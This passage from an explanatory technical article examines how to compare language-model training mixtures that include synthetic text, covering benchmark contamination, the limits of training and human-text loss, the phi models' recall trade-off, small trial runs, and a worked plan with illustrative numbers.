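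The paper's experiment on base models gives more direct evidence. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and had to keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test that were not in the prompt, word for word and with the official answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval (a set of programming problems), 85% of OpenBookQA and 80% of GSM8K. When the researchers counted every reproduced question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last among four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base's average fell by only 1.5 points.

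The adjusted average is too harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorized. Still, nobody could use ERNIE's original scores to judge its training data. The results are more reassuring for HellaSwag and PIQA, which many synthetic-data experiments use, because none of the four models reproduced a complete question from either test.

That method finds only exact copies, and synthetic text could leak a test without repeating its wording. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched the training data of the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", differently worded problems with essentially the same solution. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of competition problems from the website CodeForces. No standard method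 of cleaning training data removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the other half, whose problems the model had not seen in any form. Accuracy on unseen problems still rose by 10 to 11 points when only four in every 10,000 training items were duplicates, the rate they estimate for real training data. The model's score on a related detective test stayed flat, which they take as a sign that it had learned the benchmark rather than general reasoning. This is weak evidence because Olmo 3 started near chance on the detective test. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, generated the fine-tuning answers, which may also account for some of the gain.

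A generator trained on a benchmark could produce many near-duplicates of its questions without anyone intending it. Removing exact copies from the synthetic text would leave these in.

### A few tokens can decide an answer

Developers can keep test text from leaking into the training data by measuring human-text loss on text that people wrote after the models were trained. The main weakness of human-text loss is that it weights all tokens equally, so names, boilerplate and style can outweigh the steps that determine whether an answer is right.

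Suppose a solution to a problem has 100 tokens. Three of them decide the answer, and an error in any of the three makes it wrong. The other 97 are wording that could vary without harm. Compare two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on the 97 other tokens (nats) | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Probability of each deciding token | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Loss on each deciding token (nats) | 0.69 | 0.11 |
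| Average loss on all 100 tokens (nats) | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| Chance of getting all three right | 12.5% | 72.9% |

Model B is nearly six times as likely to get the answer right, but its average loss is 0.03 nats higher, about half the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. Its total loss is 1.8 nats lower on the deciding tokens and 4.9 nats higher on the rest. When developers only make a model larger, it usually improves on both kinds of token, which is why the average worked well in the early scaling studies. Changing the training text can improve a model on one kind and make it worse on the other.

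Gold-answer loss has the same weakness when the answer is long, because a worked solution in mathematics is mostly wording.

Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, give a real example of deciding tokens. They took a solution by OpenAI's GPT-4o to a competition mathematics problem. After each token, they had the model finish the solution 529 times and counted how often it was right. At the start, it succeeded a little less than a third of the time. After the word "negative", which the model had given a probability of 0.31, it was likely to succeed. Many other tokens in the solution had much lower probabilities, and therefore higher losses, but made little difference to the result.

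One remedy is to measure loss only on the tokens that matter, if researchers can identify them. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes a study by Fang and colleagues that classed 9% of tokens as key. Perplexity on those tokens had a correlation of −0.96 with task performance, and perplexity on the other 91% had almost none. But Fang and colleagues' key tokens were those that a model predicts much better from a long context than from a short one, so their measure mainly suits long documents. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports a test on shorter chains of reasoning, where ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82 and two versions of the key-token measure had only about 0.6.

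Even when two sentences differ in only a word or two, the rest of the sentence affects the comparison. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compared such pairs in a test of stereotypes and found that the words that mattered explained at most half of the difference in perplexity. Some of the remainder came from the full stops.

### Different human texts, different rankings

The choice of human text also affects the result. Chawla, Sahai and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Importance of Data Alignment in Downstream Model Performance*, trained GPT-2 models with 51 million parameters on medical abstracts, on the background sections of patents, or on both. They tested the models on many kinds of text and calculated an alignment coefficient for each pair of training and test sets:

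alignment = 1 − average distance between samples from the two sets

A separate program turns each text sample into a list of numbers, which are used to calculate the distance between the training text and the test text. Loss was lower when the two were closer, and this alignment accounted for about 80% of the variation in loss (r² = 0.8), though three training sets are too few for a precise estimate. The patent model's loss on new patents was about 2.9 lower than the medical model's loss on film subtitles. Some of that gap must come from the test texts, since patents and subtitles differ in entropy.

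The "downstream performance" in the study's title is loss on text, not accuracy on tasks, so the study doesn't show that similar training text makes a model more capable. It does show that loss depends strongly on the training text. In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and measured its perplexity on mathematical statements paired with translations into a formal language. Perplexity fell from 78.7 to 41.8 after training on similar pairs but rose to 94.9 after training on Wikipedia articles. Someone relying on that test alone would conclude that training on Wikipedia had made the model worse.

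They also report that perplexity fell further with 1,400 tokens of closely aligned text (to 32.4) than with about 4,100 tokens of less similar text (to 69.1). But they took the smaller set directly from the benchmark, so the model may have trained on some of the test text.

Among models that differ widely in size, the choice of human text matters much less. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked models by bits per byte on separate collections of pages from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and arXiv. The pages dated from 2025, after all the models had been released. On average, the rankings from any two collections agreed on the order of about 88% of model pairs.

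They also ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, then fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's training questions and ranked them again. The table gives the share of model pairs that two rankings order the same way, calculated from the researchers' average correlations (Kendall's tau).

| Rankings compared | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Two human texts | 88% | 89% |
| Two benchmarks | 76% | 88% |
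| A human text and a benchmark | 74% | 87% |

Before fine-tuning, benchmarks agreed with each other barely more than they agreed with human-text loss. Most of the disagreement disappeared after every model was fine-tuned for the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect from a method that needs no training questions. The method brought the models' rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test, closer together.

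In about 89% of pairs of base models, the model with the lower human-text loss before fine-tuning had the higher benchmark score after it. This is the best evidence that human-text loss reflects how capable a model can become. But the largest model had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, so almost any sensible measurement would put most pairs in the right order. The experiment doesn't directly address the harder problem of ranking models of the same size that were trained on different mixtures.

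The same measurement was much less reliable for chat models, where it was correct for only about 76% of pairs. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt explain that chat training tends to improve benchmark scores while making general text harder to predict. Loss on general text may similarly understate the task ability of a base model trained mostly on assistant-style synthetic text.

### Reasoning and recall in the phi models

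Microsoft has trained its phi models heavily on synthetic text since 2023, which makes them a good test case. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), the only human-written part of phi-1.5's training data was 6 billion tokens of code. The 14-billion-parameter phi-4 was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Generated text made up 40% of its training mixture and rewritten web pages another 15%. The rest was web text, code, books and academic papers.

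Abdin and colleagues argue that synthetic text has advantages over human writing and is more than a cheap substitute for it. One advantage is that it presents reasoning in an order that a model can follow. A person may work out a solution elsewhere and then write the final answer at the top, so a model has to predict the answer before it has seen any of the steps. When a language model writes the solution, it predicts each token from the ones before it. They also say that synthetic text is closer to the style in which the model will later reply. If a fact appears only in forum posts, a model may give it a low probability in a chat.

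These are reasons to expect better answers but not a lower loss on human text, because people do put answers first and argue on forums.

To test the limits of synthetic text, the researchers trained 13-billion-parameter models without any ordinary web text. The table shows how many points higher or lower they scored than phi-3-medium, an earlier model trained on both web and synthetic text.

| Test | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half rewritten web pages |
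|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | +4.9 | +8.1 |
| GSM8K | +2.2 | +1.8 |
| HumanEval | +12.1 | +13.3 |
| MBPP | +5.0 | +7.6 |
| MMLU | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | +4.0 | +4.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| TriviaQA | −14.8 | −7.7 |

Scores rose in mathematics and programming but fell sharply on TriviaQA, the most direct test of recall. The models also made up more facts. The new synthetic text included sources that phi-3-medium never saw, so some of the gains may come from better synthetic text rather than from leaving out the web. The fall on TriviaQA is more informative because it happened despite the better text. Abdin and colleagues showed the models one example question, so unfamiliarity with the answer format is less likely to explain the fall than it was for the ByteDance baseline.

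A later experiment, with 7-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens, shows how an average can hide this trade-off. Compared with the mixture Microsoft finally chose, giving three quarters of the mixture to synthetic text raised the average over eight tests by 0.8 points but lowered TriviaQA by 3.0. Splitting that three quarters between synthetic and ordinary web text left the average unchanged and raised TriviaQA by 6.9. Microsoft accepted a slightly lower average to protect the model's knowledge.

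The finished phi-4 beat its teacher, GPT-4o, on MATH (80.4 to 74.6) and GPQA (56.1 to 50.6). On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, phi-4 scored 3.0 and GPT-4o scored 39.4. Most of that gap is probably due to size, since Qwen 2.5, with the same number of parameters as phi-4, scored only 5.4. But phi-3, also the same size, scored 7.6. Chat training could account for some of the drop from phi-3, because it can teach a model to decline questions it can't answer, and SimpleQA gives no credit for declining.

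After the GSM1k results, a high mathematics score from a Phi model needed an independent check. Abdin and colleagues tested phi-4 on American school competitions held in November 2024, after they had finished collecting its training data, and it outscored much larger models. Leaked questions therefore can't explain its strength in mathematics, but this test doesn't rule them out as an explanation for its other scores.

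How much factual knowledge a model loses seems to depend on the kind of synthetic text it is trained on. In Microsoft's experiment, rewritten web pages halved the drop in TriviaQA scores, and in 2025 *Recycling the Web* reported higher knowledge scores from adding rewritten text. Leaving out human text altogether still seems harmful, since it also lowered accuracy on questions in the 2026 experiments by Roberts and colleagues.

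### When predicting people is the task

Microsoft compared the phi training mixtures by benchmark scores, so its experiments can't show whether choosing by human-text loss would have led to a worse mixture. Zhu and colleagues measured both human-text loss and benchmark scores on their GPT-2 models. The model trained only on Cosmopedia was far worse at predicting parliamentary debates but slightly better at answering school science questions.

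Whether that makes it a worse model depends on its use. A program that answers school science questions in English has little need to predict parliamentary debates in Finnish. But Wu and Khatua wanted a model that would reply to Reddit posts as people do, including the mockery and digressions. For that purpose, predicting human writing is the capability that matters, and a high GPQA score would not make up for failing at it.

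## When training loss can be used to compare models, and what to use otherwise

Collecting training loss takes no extra work because the training program calculates it at every step, while testing a model on dozens of tasks takes time and gives noisy results. Developers therefore have good reason to keep using training loss where it works. Whether it works depends mainly on what differs between the models. Two versions of one model saved a week apart differ only in how long they have trained, while separate models may also differ in their settings or training text.

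### One run on fixed data

While the training mixture stays the same, so does its entropy, so a falling loss means the model is getting better at predicting that mixture, or memorizing it if the text repeats. Better prediction usually brings better results on tasks. For each corpus, the checkpoints that Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied followed a smooth curve in which loss on benchmark answers fell as loss on general text fell.

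The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, complicates comparisons between runs. Developers lower it toward the end of a run, and the loss usually falls faster when they do. A model halfway through a long run therefore looks worse than one that has just finished a short run on the same number of tokens. For this reason, *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) fitted its equation for loss only to finished models.

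Outside language, researchers have found runs in which the loss kept falling while task results got worse. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) describes models trained to fill in hidden parts of recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG). The researchers then fine-tuned versions of each model saved during training on 23 classification tasks, such as identifying stages of sleep. One 46-million-parameter model trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. Between epochs 29 and 49, its loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079, while its average accuracy fell from 59.05% to 57.07%.

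The researchers chose epoch 29 because it scored highest of the versions they tested, so part of the later decline may only mean that its score was high by chance. But another model, trained on a larger collection, also scored about two points lower as its loss fell, and it did worse on 16 of the 23 tasks.

Repetition can't explain a similar result in chemistry, though it might explain the decline after fifty passes over the same recordings. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained a model with 4.87 million parameters on molecules written as strings of symbols, making four passes over 42.4 billion tokens. Loss on held-out molecules kept falling, but the model's ability to predict molecular properties peaked before the end of the first pass. The researchers also kept each saved version of the model unchanged and trained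 only a simple classifier on its output. On 26 of 36 tasks, results tended to get worse as the loss fell. The model was tiny for so much data, having trained on about 8,700 tokens per parameter by the end of the first pass, compared with Chinchilla's 20.

Both groups tested their models on tasks unlike the one the models had trained on. A language model answers questions by predicting text, as it was trained to do, so declines like these should be rarer. The declines are still a reason not to use training loss alone to decide when to stop training. A developer can score saved versions at regular intervals on held-out human text and a few tasks, and stop when neither improves. The chosen version's final score should then come from questions that weren't used to choose it, so that a lucky result doesn't inflate the score.

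### The same data with different settings

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that models trained on simplified corpora can have the same loss but perform differently on tasks. They suggested also measuring how sharply the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. Sagawa and Kojima tried that measure on their chemical models, but it didn't predict task results.

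Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found a more practical case. Weight decay is a setting that pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each training step:

new value = value after the usual update − learning rate × λ × old value

With a learning rate of 0.001 and the usual weight decay (λ) of 0.1, each step removes one ten-thousandth of a weight's old value. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on the same text, with 140 tokens per parameter. The validation loss was 2.6088 with a λ of 0.1, 2.6208 with 0.3 and 2.7064 with 1.0. They then fine-tuned each version on six sets of reasoning problems. The version with a λ of 0.3 did best, and the one with 0.1 did worst despite having the lowest loss. It did worse even than the version with a λ of 1.0, whose loss was nearly 0.10 nats higher, a larger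 difference than the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla.

This result is about how well a model learns new tasks, not what it can do straight after pretraining. The conflict was also milder in shorter runs. With 20 tokens per parameter, a λ of 1.0 gave a 4-billion-parameter model both the lowest loss and the best results after fine-tuning. Within each group of models, lower loss still tended to go with better results, although no group had more than ten models.

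Those figures are for validation loss, and training loss would have been a worse guide. Weight decay reduces overfitting, so the gap between training and validation loss shrank as λ grew. A developer who looked only at training loss would have favored low weight decay even more strongly.

Perplexity and task scores can also disagree because the task doesn't distinguish between the models. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (Großer, Heuer et al., 2026) compared 27 models with 16 million parameters each, all trained on the same text. Of these, 26 were trained with federated learning, in which many computers train a shared model without pooling their data. Perplexity on held-out text ranged from 89 to 384, but after fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, all 27 models scored between 50.0 and 53.1. Models of the same size with no pretraining scored between 50.9 and 52.6.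 GLUE therefore couldn't show whether models this small had learned anything in pretraining, so its disagreement with perplexity isn't evidence against perplexity.

Großer and colleagues also measured perplexity on the text of the GLUE questions, without fine-tuning. The models ranked in almost the same order as they did on the original perplexity measure (rank correlation 0.93). This is evidence that skill at predicting one body of human text carries over to another. Because both measures test prediction, the correlation isn't evidence about ability on tasks.

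### Different mixtures

When two models train on different mixtures, their raw training losses are not comparable, even if every other setting is the same, because the mixtures differ in entropy.

None of the models in the EEG, chemistry, weight-decay and GLUE experiments trained on deliberately added synthetic text, so the gap between prediction and task performance is not limited to synthetic data. Other changes to the training text also change its entropy, but adding synthetic text usually lowers the entropy, and with it the training loss. A developer who uses training loss to choose the share of synthetic text will therefore tend to choose the largest share available.

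The same bias can make a training curve misleading when new data enters partway through a run. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.40 nats on human documents and 1.90 on synthetic ones. With a synthetic share of 10%, the training loss is

0.9 × 2.40 + 0.1 × 1.90 = 2.35

If the developer raises the share to 40%, the next batches have an average loss of

0.6 × 2.40 + 0.4 × 1.90 = 2.20

The curve drops by 0.15 nats before the model has learned anything from the change. Developers can check for this by recording the loss on each source separately. If both curves continue smoothly through the change, the drop comes only from the new proportions. If the loss on synthetic documents then falls while the loss on human documents rises, the model is getting better at synthetic documents at the expense of human ones. Developers often bring in new data just as they lower the learning rate, so even a fall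 in both curves doesn't prove that the new data helped. Only a comparison with a second run that uses the old mixture and the same learning rates can show whether it did.

Similarly, a scaling law fitted to training loss can overstate the benefit of computation if the synthetic share grows with model size. Suppose that ten times as much computation lowers the loss by 0.10 nats when the mixture stays the same, and that a developer also raises the synthetic share for each larger model, which lowers the entropy of the mixture by 0.05 nats each time. The training loss would then fall by 0.15 nats with each tenfold increase in computation, and the fitted curve would overstate the benefit by half. To avoid this, a developer can keep the share constant and score every model on the same human text, or let the loss floor in the equation vary with the share, as Roberts and colleagues did.

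### Keeping model-written pages out of the test

Loss on human text avoids these problems only if people wrote the test text. That is becoming harder to ensure as language models generate more of the text on the web.

A fairly small amount of model-written text can reverse a comparison. Suppose two models have trained on mixtures with different synthetic shares. The model with the larger share has a loss 0.03 nats higher on human pages, but 0.20 nats lower on model-written pages. If a fraction c of the test text is model-written, the average disadvantage of this model is

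0.03 × (1 − c) − 0.20 × c

This reaches zero when c = 0.03/0.23, or about 13%. With any more model-written text than that, the model that is worse at predicting human-written text would score better on the test.

The simplest safeguard is to use pages that an archive saved before 2023, when chatbots were not yet widely used. Roberts and colleagues applied that cutoff to their human training text, and it works equally well for test text. The date of the archive copy matters more than the date printed on the page, because a site's owner may have used a model to rewrite an old article. The cutoff doesn't guarantee that all the text is human-written, since the older web also contained machine translations and automatically generated spam.

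The drawback of old pages is that a model may have trained on them. The developer has to remove the test pages and any copies or rewrites of them from the training data. Otherwise a model could learn a test page's contents from a paraphrase, which a search for exact copies wouldn't find. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt avoided this problem by testing on pages from 2025, after the release of all their models, but recent pages are the most likely to be model-written.

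A developer can test models on both a large set of old pages, checked against the training data, and a smaller set of new writing from known authors. Filtering recent pages with an automatic detector of machine-written text is a worse option. If the detector treats predictable prose as machine-written, it will also remove plain human writing and leave a test set of unusually difficult text.

The results should list each domain separately, because one domain can account for much of an average improvement, as code did for Roberts and colleagues.

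### Small trial runs

Since loss on human text doesn't determine which model is better at tasks, many developers train small models on each candidate mixture and score those models. Magnusson and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, tested how often this works. They trained models on 25 corpora, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, always with 100 tokens per parameter. They checked whether the corpus that produced the better model at a small size also did so at 1 billion parameters, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

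Their main measurement, decision accuracy, is the share of pairs of corpora for which the small models' results correctly predict the better corpus. Models with 150 million parameters scored about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. With 25 corpora there are 300 pairs, so about 60 of the predictions were wrong. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, training compute grows with the square of the model's size, so a 150-million-parameter trial uses only about 2% as much compute as training the 1-billion-parameter model.

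The ARC-Easy benchmark gave consistent predictions even with very small models, while HellaSwag needed far more compute. On BoolQ, the only trial models that predicted much better than guessing were partly trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter models. For some corpora, the scores of 1-billion-parameter models also varied substantially between random seeds, with a standard deviation as high as 2 points on most tasks.

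Magnusson and colleagues also tried fitting curves through several model sizes instead of ranking corpora at one size. The basic method has two steps. The first predicts loss from compute, C, and the second predicts accuracy from loss:

L(C) = A/C^α + E

Acc(L) = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The second equation gives an S-shaped curve, so accuracy changes little at very high or very low losses and quickly in between. None of the eight versions tested led to better decisions than ranking the corpora at a single size with the same compute. Lourie and colleagues also found that scaling laws for tasks are often unreliable. Each step of the method adds error, and the gap between two good corpora may be smaller than the error from either step.

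Changing the measurement helped more than fitting curves. For five of the ten benchmarks, the probability a small model gave to the correct answer predicted the winner better than its accuracy did. This probability is closely related to gold-answer loss. Using such measures, Magnusson and colleagues could predict the winner more than 80% of the time on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming tests, with 0.01% of the target model's compute. At 100 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 10 million parameters.

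This method may be less reliable when the data is synthetic. On the same five benchmarks, the total probability of all the answers, right and wrong, was also a good predictor. A model can raise that total just by becoming more familiar with how answers are worded. Familiarity and knowledge may improve together across ordinary web corpora, but a corpus full of generated questions and answers could improve familiarity without improving knowledge. None of the 25 corpora was mainly synthetic, so the 80% figure may not hold when choosing between corpora with different shares of synthetic data.

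The best synthetic share may also change with scale, as Kang and colleagues found for generated textbooks. Developers can partly guard against this by testing at two or more sizes to see whether the gap between mixtures is growing, shrinking or changing sign.

### Scores for quality and diversity

Scoring the text itself takes less compute because it doesn't require training any models. The FinePhrase experiments are a good test of this approach because Niklaus and colleagues trained models on many kinds of rewritten text and also measured properties of the text. In most of the experiments, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half from rewrites and half from human web pages. They changed the prompt, the generator or the web pages and kept the rest of the setup the same.

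The table compares two collections of human-written text with a mixture. FineWeb-HQ contains the FineWeb pages with the highest scores for educational value. The mixture is half FineWeb-HQ and half SmolLM2 rewrites, and its results are averaged over four prompts. Only the differences between scores matter, because the scores are not ordinary accuracies (guessing would get 50% on PIQA).

| Benchmark | DCLM | FineWeb-HQ | FineWeb-HQ and rewrites |
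|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 42.56 | 34.54 | 59.67 |
| ARC-Easy | 15.26 | 17.31 | 22.47 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 16.55 | 12.33 | 18.86 |
| TriviaQA | 13.76 | 11.62 | 16.80 |
| GSM8K | 10.87 | 10.85 | 11.71 |
| PIQA | 7.42 | 5.73 | 6.48 |
| HellaSwag | 9.25 | 7.51 | 7.82 |

Compared with DCLM, the mixture scored higher on reading, science and trivia but lower on PIQA and HellaSwag, which test common sense. Most of the drop in common-sense scores seems to come from the choice of web pages, although Niklaus and colleagues describe the pattern as a trade-off between synthetic and web text. The mixture beat FineWeb-HQ, the web text it contained, on all 12 benchmarks, including those two. In a test with one of the prompts and a different generator, replacing the FineWeb-HQ half with DCLM raised HellaSwag from 7.71 to 8.87 and PIQA from 6.07 to 7.28, while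 the overall average stayed the same.

SQuAD v2 alone accounts for more than half of the total gain over DCLM. Several of the prompts produce questions and answers about a document, so practice with that format may explain some of the gain on SQuAD v2. Leaked questions are a less likely explanation, because the rewrites shared ten-word sequences with the benchmarks slightly less often than the original web pages did. However, a search for shared sequences can't find reworded questions.

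The exact share of rewrites also matters less than the reported peak of 60 to 80% suggests. FineWeb-HQ alone averaged 11.8, and adding 10% rewrites raised the average to 15.1, which is about two thirds of the largest gain in the experiment. Between 60% and 90%, the averages were all 16.7 or 16.8, which differ by less than the variation between seeds. At 30%, roughly the share that Kang and colleagues found best by loss, the average was already 15.8, so a developer who chose the share by loss would still get most of the benefit.

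The gain also persisted as the trained models got larger. With half the text rewritten as tables, the average rose by 4.71 points at 500 million parameters and 5.23 at 6.2 billion. For a difference this large, a small trial would have been enough to tell which data was better.

Quality scores for the synthetic text were a much less reliable guide to benchmark performance. Qwen 3 followed the mathematics prompt almost perfectly, and 78.9% of the equations in its rewrites were correct. SmolLM2 often failed to follow the instructions, left out solutions and got only 57.3% of its equations right. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text averaged 16.55 on the benchmarks across the four prompts, while those trained on Qwen 3's averaged 14.49. Across all six generators, the rank correlation between arithmetic accuracy and benchmark average is about −0.7. The most accurate generator produced the worst-performing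 models, but six generators are too few to conclude that errors help.

Niklaus and colleagues think variety explains SmolLM2's success. Its outputs had 1,897 different openings, while Qwen 3's had only 40, and 7,619 of 10,000 Qwen 3 outputs began with the same ten characters. The other generators don't fit this explanation well. Gemma 3 had 1,857 openings but came fifth out of six, while Falcon 3 had 476 and came second. SmolLM2 had also been trained on rewriting tasks beforehand, which may matter more than variety. Across a larger set of their results, they report a correlation of −0.29 between rigid formatting and benchmark performance, which is too weak to be a basis for choosing a dataset.

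Educational scores help identify better data for some tasks but mislead on others. When Niklaus and colleagues compared the highest- and lowest-scoring FineWeb pages, using the high-scoring pages raised ARC-Easy from 3.87 to 17.31 but lowered HellaSwag from 8.95 to 7.51. Buteau reports in *Synthetic data needs recipes not bigger generators* that some of the rewriting formats that trained the best models received lower quality scores than the original pages. A classifier that has learned to recognize educational prose may give a table a low score just because it isn't prose.

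A diversity score called G-Vendi may do better. Backlist's *Synthetic Data Playbook* entry reports that it stood out as a predictor of quality across 83 synthetic-data experiments, while most other diversity scores failed to predict quality. G-Vendi uses a small model to calculate how each document would change that model's parameters, then measures how varied those changes are. Two documents that teach the same thing in different words should therefore count as similar. G-Vendi looks useful for narrowing a long list of candidate datasets before any training, but it can't show which tasks will improve because it describes only the text.

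### A plan for comparing two mixtures

Suppose a developer wants to train a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens and must choose between a data mixture with 20% rephrased text and one with 60%. A reasonable comparison would go as follows.

1. Decide what the model is for, choose the tests and write down how much each one counts before seeing any results.
2. Set aside human test pages from several domains, using archive copies from before 2023 and some new writing by known authors. Remove these pages, their copies and any rewrites of them from both mixtures.
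3. Train models with 150 million and 500 million parameters on each mixture and on human text alone, using 100 tokens per parameter and three random seeds. Keep the tokenizer, learning rates and total number of tokens the same for all mixtures at each size.
4. Measure loss in bits per byte on each human domain, gold-answer loss on tasks that are too hard for small models, and accuracy on the rest. Include newly written questions, and put worked examples in the prompts so that every model knows the expected format.
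5. Give all the models the same short fine-tuning and test them again, because the ranking may change.

The 18 pretraining runs would use about 3.5% as much compute as the final model. The results at 500 million parameters might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Measurement | 20% rephrased | 60% rephrased | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss (nats per token) | 2.42 | 2.21 | not used |
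| Human-text loss, web pages (bits per byte) | 0.900 | 0.908 | 0.002 |
| Human-text loss, forum posts (bits per byte) | 1.080 | 1.130 | 0.003 |
| Gold-answer loss, mathematics (bits per byte) | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Science questions correct | 46.0% | 48.5% | 0.7 points |
| Short factual questions correct | 14.0% | 11.8% | 0.6 points |

With three seeds per mixture, the standard error of the difference between two mixtures is √(2/3), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation between seeds. If a task's scores had a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, as some did in Magnusson and colleagues' experiments, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, and a 2-point gap would be weak evidence that the mixtures differ. In the table, the gaps on both sets of questions are more than three times their standard errors, so they are probably real.

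The choice depends on what the model is for, not on the large gap in training loss. The 60% mixture is better for a science tutor that can look up facts in a textbook, while the 20% mixture is better for a model meant to write like forum users or to answer factual questions from memory. A developer who needs both could try a 40% mixture. If the smaller models rank the mixtures differently from the larger ones, a further trial at 1 or 2 billion parameters would be worth running before the full run.
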